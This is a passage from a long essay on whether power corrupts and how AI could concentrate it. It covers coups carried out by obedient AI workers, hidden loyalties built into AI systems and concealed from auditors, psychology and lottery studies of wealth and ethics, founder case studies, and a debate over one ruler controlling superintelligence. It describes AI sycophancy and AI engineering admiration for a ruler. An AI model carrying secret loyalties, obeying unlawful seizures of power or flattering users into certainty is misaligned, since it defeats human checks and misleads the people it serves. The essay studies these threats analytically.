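These risks can make each other worse. A chief executive who had replaced all their staff with obedient AI could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system with no employees there to notice. Someone with much better AI than the auditors have could hide that loyalty from them.

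The report also estimates how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030 the largest company may have computers that perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even a million tireless workers would be more than most governments employ.

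A coup doesn't always need many people. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because nobody with enough force stopped them. So people can prevent a coup by intervening as well as by refusing to help, and an army of machines that obeyed one person would remove both checks.

### Could the machines refuse?

The most hopeful objection is that AI could refuse too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers build systems that follow the law and won't help with a coup, and that independent groups test them. A machine that reliably refused would be better than a frightened soldier, since nobody could threaten its family. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Fifty soldiers might include three who refuse, but if one copy obeys an illegal order, the other 49 probably will too. In the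 table, the 50 copies would count as about one helper. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers.

Human refusal has often failed too. Between 1950 and 2010 there were more than 200 successful coups, and soldiers or other armed supporters helped with many of them. Countries where soldiers readily join coups would lose less protection if machines replaced their soldiers. Established democracies would lose more, because they have had few coups, which the report attributes partly to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions.

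It is also uncertain whether a few people will keep the best AI to themselves. When the report appeared, the cost of the most advanced models was rising about 2.5 times a year, but the cost of matching a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Competitors can therefore often catch up within a year or two, and spies might steal a model sooner. Davidson and colleagues consider these points but think the pressures towards concentration are stronger, partly because a lead of a few months could become very large if AI began to speed up its own development.

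The report makes no claim about how many leaders would seize power if they could. It argues that those who would do so would face fewer obstacles, and this argument doesn't depend on Acton being right. But it says a leader would most likely begin by wanting only a little more power. In that case, the gradual change that Bendahan and colleagues saw over 15 decisions would matter, because someone who would never plan a coup might still reach one through smaller steps.

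### Worse people or greater damage

We can roughly estimate the danger from a powerful person by multiplying three things:

expected harm = chance of trying something harmful × chance that nobody stops it × damage if it succeeds

Corruption makes a person more likely to try to abuse power. AI can make the abuse more likely to succeed, by replacing helpers who might refuse, and more harmful, by extending that person's power over more people.

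Corruption can't add very much to the harm from minor selfishness. In the Swiss experiment, 39% of the leaders with the least power already took extra money. Even if power made every leader take it, the share would rise only to 100%, or about 2.6 times as much. But the number of people affected could rise by a factor of thousands or millions. So when a person with AI does something that many people would do anyway, such as overcharging strangers by a few cents, nearly all the extra harm comes from the larger number of people affected.

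Rare and extreme acts are different. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would try to take over a country if given the means, and that years of great power would raise this to one in 100. Corruption would then make an attempt a hundred times more likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the true ones, because experimenters study small wrongs that many people will commit for a few dollars. So the evidence is weakest for the acts where corruption could make the most difference.

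If great power only increases the damage people can do, choosing carefully who gets the strongest AI might be enough. If it also makes them worse, a person who was trustworthy when chosen may not stay that way, and the honesty test in the Swiss experiment wouldn't have identified the leaders who were safe to promote. Requiring several people to agree before anyone can use the most dangerous capabilities would help in both cases, provided those people are free to refuse.

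## What do the very rich and technology founders show?

Some very rich people already act on the scale of a government department, or even a small state, without holding office. They can launch satellites, buy newspapers or pay for vaccination campaigns. They are the closest living comparison to people made powerful by AI.

Billionaires resemble people made powerful by AI in several ways. Their capability is private and comes mostly from hired expertise, much as a person with AI gets theirs from models, and they can get most of what they want without anyone's goodwill. But their employees can resign, object or talk to reporters. Journalists follow the very rich, courts can fine their companies, and customers can go elsewhere. Someone working alone with AI may face none of these restraints. If the rich behave badly despite them, people with AI might behave worse. Any good behavior by the rich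 may be partly due to restraints that people with AI may lack.

### Expensive cars at a crossing

Psychologists who study wealth mostly measure social class, which combines income, education and occupation, or ask people where they stand compared with others. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) makes the best-known claim about class and ethics, and all seven of its studies supported that claim.

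In the first study, observers at a busy junction in California graded 274 cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-graded cars were more likely to cut in before their turn. In the second study, a member of the research team waited at a pedestrian crossing, and drivers of higher-graded cars were less likely to stop. In a laboratory, people who had compared themselves with those at the bottom of society, and so felt relatively high in it, took an average of 1.17 sweets from a jar meant for children, compared with 0.60 for people who had compared themselves with those at the top. Higher-class participants were also more likely to say they would hide from a job candidate that the job would soon disappear. Higher-class participants overstated their scores more in a dice game too, which the researchers could detect because they had fixed every total at 12.

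Piff and colleagues thought that people with more money depend less on others, so they put their own interests first and see less wrong with greed. This is close to Fiske's account of why people ignore those they don't need, and it would apply directly to someone whom AI had made independent of others.

The evidence was weaker than the number of studies suggests. Only 13 cars in the crossing study had the top grade and five had the lowest, and most of the seven results only just reached significance. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) describes a calculation by Francis, who found that even if the effect were real, seven studies of this size would all succeed about 2% of the time. That would be the case if each study had a 57% chance of success (0.57⁷ ≈ 0.02). Francis concluded that successful results had probably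 been more likely to be published than failures.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung, Vosgerau and colleagues, 2023) repeated both driving studies in preregistered form, with enough drivers to detect the effect, and found no evidence that drivers of better cars behaved worse. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) tested another 2012 claim, that thinking about the benefits of greed makes poorer people as unethical as richer ones. FORRT lists the result as mixed and says greed made no difference once the researchers pooled their data with the original.

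The largest test, *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025), repeated 22 studies with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half of the original findings held up. In the imagined job negotiation, higher-class people were slightly less likely to lie in three of the countries, the opposite of the original finding, and there was no significant difference in Switzerland.

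However, the same project found that people of higher class were more narcissistic and felt more entitled, except in Switzerland. In the United States the correlations were about 0.27 and 0.25. The Melbourne researchers thought power leads to misuse through entitlement, yet better-off people show the entitlement but mostly not the dishonesty. Perhaps entitlement rarely leads to wrongdoing when little depends on the choice, or perhaps something else about these people, such as having less need of the money, offsets the entitlement.

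Batruch and colleagues also confirmed that higher-class people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in the runaway trolley dilemma, in both countries where they asked. Many philosophers would make the same choice, and it isn't corruption. But the same reasoning could justify a great deal of harm by someone with the power to decide who is sacrificed.

### Who gives more?

Before the study of drivers, Piff's group had argued in *Having less, giving more* (2010) that lower-class people were also more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful. Korndörfer and colleagues checked this against large surveys, the biggest with over 37,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to donate and to volunteer, gave a larger percentage of their income, and were more trustworthy in a game with a stranger. The researchers did not find Piff's effect under any condition.

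They also explained why many people believe that the poor give a larger share. In one American survey, among households that donated, the poorest gave 4.3% of their income and the richest 2.1%. But these figures leave out everybody who gave nothing, and poor households are less likely to give. If, to use invented percentages, 20% of the poor households and 60% of the rich ones donated, the poor would give 0.86% of their income on average (0.2 × 4.3) and the rich 1.26% (0.6 × 2.1).

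*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues, combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were slightly more helpful and generous, with a correlation of 0.065. If class and helpfulness both follow a bell curve, a person of above-average class would have about a 52% chance of being more helpful than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they couldn't.

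This last result would be worrying if it meant that the rich are generous to protect their reputations, since a person with secret AI has no reputation to protect. But Wu (2025) notes in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* that only a few studies tested it. Batruch and colleagues compared private and public giving in an experiment and found no sign that class mattered more in either. Even if the result holds, it means only that the rich are no more generous than others in private, not that they are less generous.

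*Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026) reanalysed 245 of the studies and found that contact mattered more. The correlation between class and helping was 0.10 when helping didn't involve meeting the person in need, as with a donation, and 0.03 when it did. The researchers suggest that working-class people see themselves as more connected to others, which matters most face to face, while money makes it easier for richer people to help from a distance.

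If they are right, much of the difference comes from how much people have to give up to help, and AI would change that. Someone who would never spend ten years building a free medical service might build one if it took a week and required no paid staff. AI would also make it easier to do harm. And people made powerful by AI would mostly affect people they never meet, so whatever feelings lead people to help someone in front of them would have little influence.

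### A letter from a grandfather

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves, and the rich may have more reason to exaggerate their generosity. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) therefore used misdelivered envelopes, a method Stoop had tried in Tilburg. They chose 180 expensive and 180 cheap homes in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the poor households.

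Each household received an envelope addressed to someone else. The paper was thin enough to show a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either a banknote or a card that only the grandson could use to claim the same amount. The households did not know they were in a study, and reposting the letter took about three minutes.

| What was in the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
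|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| A card of no use to anyone but the grandson | 86% | 48% |

The rich returned far more in both cases. The card is the better test of character, because a poor family gained nothing by keeping it. Financial pressure explains part of the remaining gap. Poor households became about eight percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. Just after payday the gap for the cards was about 31 points instead of 38. Andreoni and colleagues can't say what explains the rest. *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods* (Holland, Silva and Mace, 2012) reports a similar result from an experiment in London, where the odds of getting a lost letter back were 91% lower in the poorest neighbourhoods than in the wealthiest.

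The Dutch households could have kept the cash without anyone finding out, so they resemble people with secret AI more closely than the drivers in California do. Money had not made the rich ones dishonest in secret, but the sum meant almost nothing to them. As a share of wealth, €100 for a rich household in the study is equivalent to €1.09 for a poor one.

### Millionaires and the taxman

*Giving behavior of millionaires* (Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy, 2015) reports experiments with Dutch people who had at least €1 million in the bank. In a dictator game with a low-income stranger, the millionaires gave away about 70% of the money, far above the usual 28% and more than in any earlier study. They gave less in an ultimatum game, where the stranger could refuse the offer. Most people do the reverse. The result suggests that the millionaires wanted to help a stranger who had no power over the outcome,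 but bargained when the stranger could refuse.

That is encouraging if you worry about people who no longer need others' consent, but the sum was again trivial for the givers, who also knew that the recipient was poor.

The evidence on tax is much less flattering. Tax offices often estimate evasion through random audits, which in Scandinavia detect less than 5% at every level of wealth. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, got better information about the richest households by matching names on customer lists leaked from offshore financial firms to official wealth records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the taxes they owed. An earlier draft, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, put the figure for the whole population at about 3%.

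The rich people who return a stranger's letter may not be the same people who hide money from the state, since the top 0.01% had fortunes of tens of millions of dollars and most of Andreoni's rich households did not. The harms also differ. Keeping the letter deprives one boy of his grandfather's present, while hiding a bank account costs each fellow citizen almost nothing, and people tend to ignore how many others share a loss.

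Another explanation is that the very rich have more opportunity to evade tax. An employee whose salary the company reports to the tax office can't easily hide it, and a Swiss bank has little reason to risk a scandal for someone with a few thousand francs. If ordinary people could hide income as safely as the very rich, many of them might. The 2017 version of the paper includes some evidence for this view. Alstadsæter and colleagues found that evaders who had declared their money under an amnesty didn't then start avoiding more tax legally, which people determined not to pay might be expected to do.

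On this explanation, wealth gave people access to expert helpers with an interest in keeping quiet, rather than making them worse. AI could give the same access to many more people. It could also make evasion harder to discover. Auditors missed most of the evasion at the top, and we know about it because Hervé Falciani, who worked for HSBC's Swiss bank, took its records and leaked them. A person whose accounts are handled by AI systems would have no such employee to worry about.

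### Money won in a lottery

We can't learn what wealth does to people by comparing founders with everyone else, because founders may have been unusual before they were rich. The difference between the groups has two parts:

difference now = difference before they were rich + change caused by wealth and power

In *Smart and Illicit*, Levine and Rubinstein (2017) used an American survey that had followed people since their youth to study those who went on to run incorporated businesses. As teenagers, these people had tended to score high on aptitude tests and to break rules, for example by skipping school, using drugs or stealing. Leckelt and colleagues (2022) found that German millionaires who had made their own money were more willing to take risks than those who had inherited it. Since the heirs were rich too, wealth alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

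Lotteries come close to isolating the second part, because chance decides which ticket buyers get rich. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023) matched the winners of Swedish lotteries to records of criminal convictions. Richer people in the general population commit fewer crimes, but winning money didn't significantly change the risk of a conviction, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of more crime. The results rule out a reduction in crime even a fifth as large as the ordinary gap between rich and poor would suggest.

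Money did not noticeably corrupt or improve the winners, so the good behaviour of higher-class people in the surveys may come from the kind of people they already were rather than from their wealth. But convictions are a crude measure of character, since a winner who became colder towards friends or started hiding income abroad would probably not appear in the records.

Winning the lottery did change people's politics. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) compared British winners before and after their wins, and found that they moved towards right-wing parties and became less egalitarian, more so after bigger wins. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) found that American winners were more hostile to taxes on inherited wealth, but that their broader opinions about inequality and the role of government hardly changed. So the winners came to favour policies that suited their new position. This need not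 count as corruption, but a person who comes to see their own interests as fair could do much more harm with the capabilities of a state than with one vote.

Researchers know less about how real winners give. The people who received $10,000 from two wealthy donors gave nearly 17% of it to charity, but $10,000 is a small sum by a founder's standards. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which people who had doubled their money by luck gave a stranger about 37% of it, compared with about 27% for those whose money had stayed the same. The researchers think lucky people feel less entitled to keep the money because they don't feel they have earned it. Founders usually feel they have earned theirs, and people who build their own AI systems might too.

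Lottery winners also keep most of their old lives. Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so most of them presumably kept their jobs and colleagues. They gained some independence but no new ability to affect strangers. The lottery evidence therefore suggests that moderate wealth by itself does little harm to character, but it doesn't show what happens to people who also gain power over many strangers.

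### Starlink in Ukraine

A technology founder can control a service that an army relies on. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded and controls, runs Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on the service there. Ukrainian soldiers soon relied on it to communicate and to guide drones.

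In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones sent to attack Russian ships near Crimea lost their connection. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to cut Starlink coverage. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that there had been no coverage near Crimea and that Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a separate shutdown in autumn 2022 in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that Ukrainian troops had lost contact with each other. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

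Nobody has shown that Musk made money from these choices. Many people would think avoiding a wider war was a good reason to refuse, and government officials might have made the same decision. So the case is weak evidence that power corrupts, but it shows that a privately owned capability can let one person make a decision about war with no duty to consult anyone.

The arrangement has since become more ordinary. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the American government a customer with its own demands. In early 2026, after Ukraine complained that Russian drones were using the network, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals there.

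### Sixty-one per cent of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta because his shares have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. According to Meta's filings for 2025, he had about 61% of the votes while owning roughly 13% of the company, so he could win an ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposed him. Some shareholders regularly propose giving all shares equal votes, but their proposals fail.

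Zuckerberg has given two reasons for keeping control of Facebook. In a 2018 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said that his control protects the company from shareholders with short-term aims and lets it do what is best for its users over time. In a recording of a staff meeting that The Verge published in 2019, he said that without control he would have been fired several times. Both reasons may be true, but a founder whom nobody can dismiss can ignore valid objections as well as pressure to make money quickly.

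In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes from users instead. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Whether or not he was right, he changed how false claims spread among a very large number of people, and no shareholder or user could have stopped him.

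Zuckerberg's case is better evidence about who seeks power than about how power changes people. He told his staff that he had focused on voting control early on. He wanted it before he had a large company to control, so great wealth can't have made him want it. Anyone who works hard to get exclusive access to a very capable AI system may also have wanted power before having it.

Regulators can still restrain a founder whose voting control is secure. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, now Meta, $5 billion for breaking its promises about users' privacy. But the company paid the fine, and Zuckerberg kept his job.

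### Musk in government

Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. On his first day back in office, Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team meant to cut spending, and Musk became its public face. The White House told a court that he was only a senior adviser with no authority to make decisions. In practice, members of DOGE went into one agency after another and pressed for cuts to contracts and staff.

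The clearest public effect was on USAID, the American foreign aid agency. In February 2025 Musk wrote that his team had spent a weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper", and in July the agency closed. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected in the medical journal *The Lancet* that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure is a forecast from a statistical model, and the cuts were formally the administration's decision. When Bill Gates accused Musk of contributing to the deaths of poor children, Musk said this was false.

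He justified the cuts by saying that the United States would go bankrupt unless someone reduced its deficit, and that much of the spending was waste or fraud. People making decisions with small stakes don't have a justification like this. Someone can believe that saving a country is worth some harm without disliking aid workers or their patients.

Some restraints on Musk worked better than others. In March 2025 a judge found that the dismantling of USAID had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court soon suspended the judge's order. Customers may have had more effect. Protesters gathered outside the showrooms of Tesla, his car company, and its profit fell by 71% in the first quarter of 2025, partly for other reasons. On the day Tesla reported this, Musk said he would spend much less time on government work, and he left at the end of May. In November the head of the federal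 personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, and in December Musk said he wouldn't work on DOGE again.

Fame probably made the reaction stronger. In *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* (2023), 2,110 Americans judged the same unethical acts less acceptable and more harmful when a person of high status had committed them. An unknown person with equal reach would not be judged as harshly, and would have no showrooms where protesters could gather.

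### Giving away a fortune

Other founders have used their reach to save lives. In May 2025 Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, said he would give away nearly all his wealth, and his foundation would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. He said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people.

Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of Duty Free Shoppers, is more relevant to the question of secrecy. In 1984 he secretly transferred his share of the business to a foundation, and for more than ten years he gave money on the condition that nobody named him. He got no public credit for giving during those years, and he could have kept the money just as quietly. He gave away about $8 billion in all and lived in a rented flat.

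Giving is still a use of power. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large foundations let rich people shape public life without answering to voters or customers. Someone who disagrees with Gates about which diseases to fight can't vote him out. So in the best and worst cases alike, one person's judgement decides what happens to many others, and the results depend on how good that judgement is.

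### A few founders out of three thousand

Forbes counted just over 3,000 billionaires in 2025, and most people could name perhaps ten. Journalists write about the ones who do startling things. If 30 billionaires abused their power badly, newspapers could cover them for years, even though the other 99% had not. Generous founders are just as unrepresentative. We therefore can't use Musk, Zuckerberg, Gates or Feeney to estimate how often people with great private power abuse it.

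These cases also can't show whether power changed anyone. To find out what money and reach did to Musk, we would need to know how he would have behaved if his companies had failed, which nobody can test. Power may have spoiled him, as his critics may think, or he may have been just as impatient with rules when he had less power. Everything in the record fits both accounts, but they call for different precautions when a government has to decide who may use a very capable AI system.

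A single case can prove that something is possible. One businessman refused a country's request in the middle of a battle, and no law required him to explain, which might have seemed far-fetched before 2022. Such cases matter more when the possible harm is very large, because a few dangerous billionaires can be a problem for the public even if the typical one isn't dangerous. In a world with 3,000 billionaires, 2,990 could be decent and the public could still depend on what the other ten decided to do. Cheap, capable AI could raise the number of such people far above 3,000.

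## Would power that nobody can take away make people better?

In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied the deaths of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800 and concluded that about 15% were murdered. Rulers who fear being overthrown have a reason to imprison or kill possible rivals that safe rulers lack, so some writers blame the cruelty of past rulers more on that fear than on power itself.

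AI could end rulers' fear of losing power. A ruler whose army and police were loyal machines might be the first person in history whose power was fully secure. If past kings treated people badly because of that fear, this ruler should treat people better. But if they had other reasons, this ruler could be just as bad, and nobody could do anything about it.

### Ten rounds of drafts

In August 2026, Seth Herd and a pseudonymous blogger called cousin_it published a written debate about this question on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI. They exchanged statements privately and revised them in response to each other about ten times over a month, until both were ready to stop, though they still disagreed. Herd's statement grew too long for the debate, so he included only a summary there and published the full argument as Herd (2026), *Extreme concentration of power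 over ASI has non-obvious advantages*.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person. The debate assumes that it obeys its owner, though both Herd and cousin_it would rather that nobody built it, or that it followed moral values instead of orders. They disagree about whether it would be worse for many people to control ASI or only a few. Herd thinks many would be worse, because any owner might use it to invent a terrible weapon, and preventing this would take surveillance so complete that whoever ran it would have concentrated power anyway. cousin_it thinks a few would be worse, and that defences will improve along with weapons.

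### Why Herd thinks secure power improves people

Herd thinks that "power corrupts" describes a real pattern in history but gets the cause wrong. In his view competition for power corrupts, while secure power "probably purifies". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill, at least when their own circumstances are good.
2. Competition makes people worse, and gaining power has nearly always meant harsher competition.
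3. A ruler with a loyal ASI and no rivals would have nothing to compete for and nothing to fear.
4. So the average ruler would behave better, and would become a better person over the years.

He adds that generosity would become cheap. A simple rule captures this, in which a ruler helps people if

weight given to other people × benefit to them > cost to the ruler

Suppose a Russian noble values a rouble for a serf one-hundredth as much as a rouble for himself. Cutting his serfs' payments by 1,000 roubles would cost him 1,000 roubles, and he would value their gain at only 10, so he doesn't do it. If an AI could give the serfs the same benefit at a cost to him of one rouble, he would agree, without having become any kinder. So this part of Herd's case doesn't depend on power making people better.

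Herd argues that rulers' ignorance would also end. He thinks bad management killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Advisers have always had reasons to tell rulers what they want to hear. Herd expects a very capable ASI to know the truth and to tell it unless the ruler explicitly asks for flattery.

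Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90–99% if one powerful person controls ASI for as long as they want. He gives a 1–10% chance of a horrible outcome, caused by a ruler who is extremely sadistic or has no empathy. Together these ranges leave no probability for futures that are merely bad, such as one in which everybody eats well but nobody may criticise the ruler. Herd considers such futures but thinks they would rarely last, because the ruler would eventually change their mind.

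He thinks the early years could be bad and that a small group would be safer than one person, but he calls his own guesses unreliable because hardly anyone has analysed the question closely.

### Why cousin_it expects the opposite

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. His main example is Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. One person's character can't explain both, so cousin_it attributes the difference mostly to the size of the power gap. He would expect a department head, too, to bully a junior clerk more than a senior one.

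A ruler with ASI wouldn't need anybody's labour, which removes one motive for exploiting people but also one reason to keep them. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need the Native Americans either. A ruler with wealth to spare for creatures he liked might design new ones he liked better than us. Even a well-meaning ruler could force a religion or an ideology on everyone.

He also doubts that the honest adviser would ever exist, since rulers choose their advisers and already object to AI that might refuse them. An AI that always agreed with a ruler could make other people seem less and less real to him. Among several such rulers, cousin_it expects that those who spent least on ordinary people would win.

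### What happens when power is under threat

Psychologists have tested the easier half of Herd's claim, that people with power behave worse when they might lose it. In five experiments reported in *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) found that leaders mostly served their group. But when the hierarchy was unstable, leaders with a strong wish to dominate, unlike those without it, withheld useful information, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable one from having any influence.

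In later experiments, reported in Mead and Maner's *On keeping your enemies close*, dominant leaders also sought to be near a group member who threatened their position, apparently to monitor that person. The leaders did this only when their power was unstable.

These results support Herd, with one exception. Rivalry inside the group made leaders in the 2010 experiments behave worse, but they stopped acting selfishly toward their own members when the group was competing against another group. A ruler of the whole world would have neither kind of rival, and so would lose any benefit of competing with outsiders.

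The threat of losing power can also make other faults worse. Georgesen and Harris (2006), in *Holding onto power*, randomly assigned 242 people to be bosses or employees and told some bosses that their position was insecure. They also led some bosses to expect little of their employee. Pairs whose boss had low expectations rated the employee and the experience worst, and the employee was offered less prize money. These effects were strongest when the boss had also been told that their position was insecure.

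Marlon Mooijman, a social psychologist, traces the problem to distrust. In *On the determinants and consequences of punishment goals* (2016), he put 62 Dutch students in control of how a group would share its chips. He told half that they might lose this position at random, and the other half that it couldn't change. On a scale from 1 to 7, distrust of the group averaged 4.44 among students who might lose their position and 3.72 among the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

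The "stable" students still rated the instability of their position at 5.16 out of 7, only slightly below the unstable group's 5.71, so Mooijman was comparing two groups of rather insecure people. The experiment also can't show whether secure power makes people more trusting than they would be without power, because everyone in it had power. And he measured what students expected of other people, not how they treated them.

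The published version, *Leader power, power stability, and interpersonal trust* (Mooijman, van Dijk and colleagues, 2019), adds a field study. According to Rice Business, powerful managers who thought their jobs were unstable expressed more distrust of their subordinates. This matters because leaders act on distrust. In Leiden University's *Power causes distrust* (2016), Mooijman explains that leaders punish people because they expect them to break the rules, and that these punishments work badly and may make things worse.

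The political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) studied sentencing in Pennsylvania, where trial judges must win a public vote to keep their jobs, and found that sentences grew longer as the vote approached. The judges may have been giving voters what they wanted, but people still went to prison for longer because powerful people were worried about losing their positions.

Most people made powerful by AI would also be at risk of losing that power. Their supplier could withdraw the model, or a rival could get a better one next month. The experiments on threatened power therefore apply better to someone racing to build a company with AI than to Herd's ruler.

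For Herd's argument to apply to a ruler nobody can remove, he has to show that secure power leaves people no worse than they were without power, or even makes them better. It isn't enough to show that insecurity does harm. The Swiss leaders who could take extra money from their followers are evidence against him. Their followers had no way to remove them, yet more of the leaders took money as their power grew. Fear of losing power apparently isn't the only reason powerful people behave badly.

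### Feeling inadequate on a safe throne

A powerful person can also fear looking incompetent. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies in which power was linked to aggression only among people who felt incompetent in the area where they held it. The pattern appeared in workplaces, among people who recalled having power, and among people given power in a laboratory. In two of the studies, boosting participants' sense of their own worth eliminated the aggression. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple ‘Thanks’ Can Tame the Barking Boss* describes similar work by Fast, which suggests that appreciation can calm a harsh boss.

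An ASI could protect a ruler from every plot, but he might still feel inadequate. He would know that it did everything better than he could, and that his subjects knew this too. He might feel like a fraud, or he might take credit for its work and feel magnificent.

A commenter on the debate argued that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator would probably want to shape the culture until everybody thought well of him. Herd agreed that this was a good point, but replied that being disliked is far less stressful than expecting a successor to torture your family to death, and that the easiest way to be liked is to give people good lives. He also said that the ruler could have the ASI engineer universal admiration, which need not be very harmful in itself.

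That last concession weakens Herd's argument more than he acknowledges. Herd expects the ruler to improve partly because critics will call him a tyrant and a buffoon, which will make him wonder whether they are right. If the ASI has made everyone admire the ruler, he will have no critics to make him doubt himself.

The ruler could instead get his reassurance from the ASI. Going by Fast and Chen's results, this should make him less aggressive. But in the experiments on sycophantic AI, supportive replies made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. So a flattered ruler might be gentle in person but still refuse to reverse a disastrous policy.

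### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

As king of the Belgians from 1865, Leopold had to work with a constitution and an elected parliament. From 1885 he also owned the Congo Free State, which he never visited and whose people could not hold him to account. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), the historian Adam Hochschild describes how Leopold's soldiers took women hostage until their husbands had gathered enough wild rubber, burned villages that resisted, and cut off hands. Hochschild thinks the population fell by about ten million. Other researchers put the loss much lower, and nobody can be sure because no one had taken a census.

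Fear of overthrow can't explain Leopold's violence in the Congo, since nobody there could depose him and his throne in Brussels was safe. But he was under financial pressure, because he had sunk a fortune into the colony, borrowed from the Belgian state, and knew that rubber plantations elsewhere would soon undercut his wild rubber. Herd says that Leopold's greed caused the horrors and that a ruler with ASI would have no use for such greed. Leopold's case doesn't fit this argument very well, because the violence continued after rubber had made him extremely rich.

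It isn't a clean example for cousin_it either. Hochschild reports that the rubber regions of the neighbouring French Congo lost people at a similar rate, although France was a republic. So the killing required people who profited from the villagers and didn't answer to them, but not one man with absolute power. That supports cousin_it's claim about the power gap, but is little evidence of what absolute power did to Leopold's character.

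A commenter on Herd's essay found its approach far too charitable. He wrote that Herd had shown only that powerful people hurt others whenever they get a little profit or pleasure from it, which is what being evil normally means. Herd replied that powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that he was describing a world in which profit no longer mattered.

The commenter is right that a motive doesn't excuse a crime, but whether a ruler has anything left to gain matters a lot for predicting what they will do. An ASI can make food and houses cheap, but some things can come only from other people, such as obedience, worship or agreement about God. Abundance wouldn't make it easier for a ruler who wanted these to be generous, because leaving people free would mean giving those things up.

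### Serfs, Huguenots and the Great Terror

Herd's longest historical example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, when nobles controlled the labour of millions of peasants. He writes that the nobles were mostly selfish and only rarely sadistic, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. He says his knowledge of the period is "entirely based on asking Fable and Sol about it", which are two AI models.

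Historians would accept part of this. In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), Steven Hoch studied one large estate where flogging was routine, and most of it served to enforce work and order. But a decree of 1803 allowed nobles to free whole villages by agreement, and by 1861, when the tsar abolished serfdom, they had used it to free perhaps one or two serfs in a hundred. Some nobles owned tens of thousands of people and could easily have spared a village. Such people may be generous only when they have to give up almost nothing.

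Herd also says that in every historical example he has come across, rulers inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons. Louis XIV is a fairly good counterexample. In 1685, when he had been king for 42 years and no one in France could challenge him, he banned Protestant worship. Soldiers bullied families into converting, and about 200,000 Protestants fled, taking valuable skills to France's rivals. Louis wanted a kingdom with one faith, which he thought would also be more united. Officials had misled him about how many Protestants had already converted. An honest adviser could have corrected the numbers but could not have changed his wish for a single faith.

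Stalin is a harder case for the idea that security makes rulers kinder. By the mid-1930s he had defeated all his rivals, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police shot nearly 700,000 people. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk explains this largely by Stalin's fear of traitors in a coming war, while Stephen Kotkin stresses that nobody was in a position to threaten him. Both could be right, because Stalin could have been safe without feeling safe. Herd's theory applies only if the ruler feels safe, and someone as suspicious as Stalin might come to suspect the ASI.

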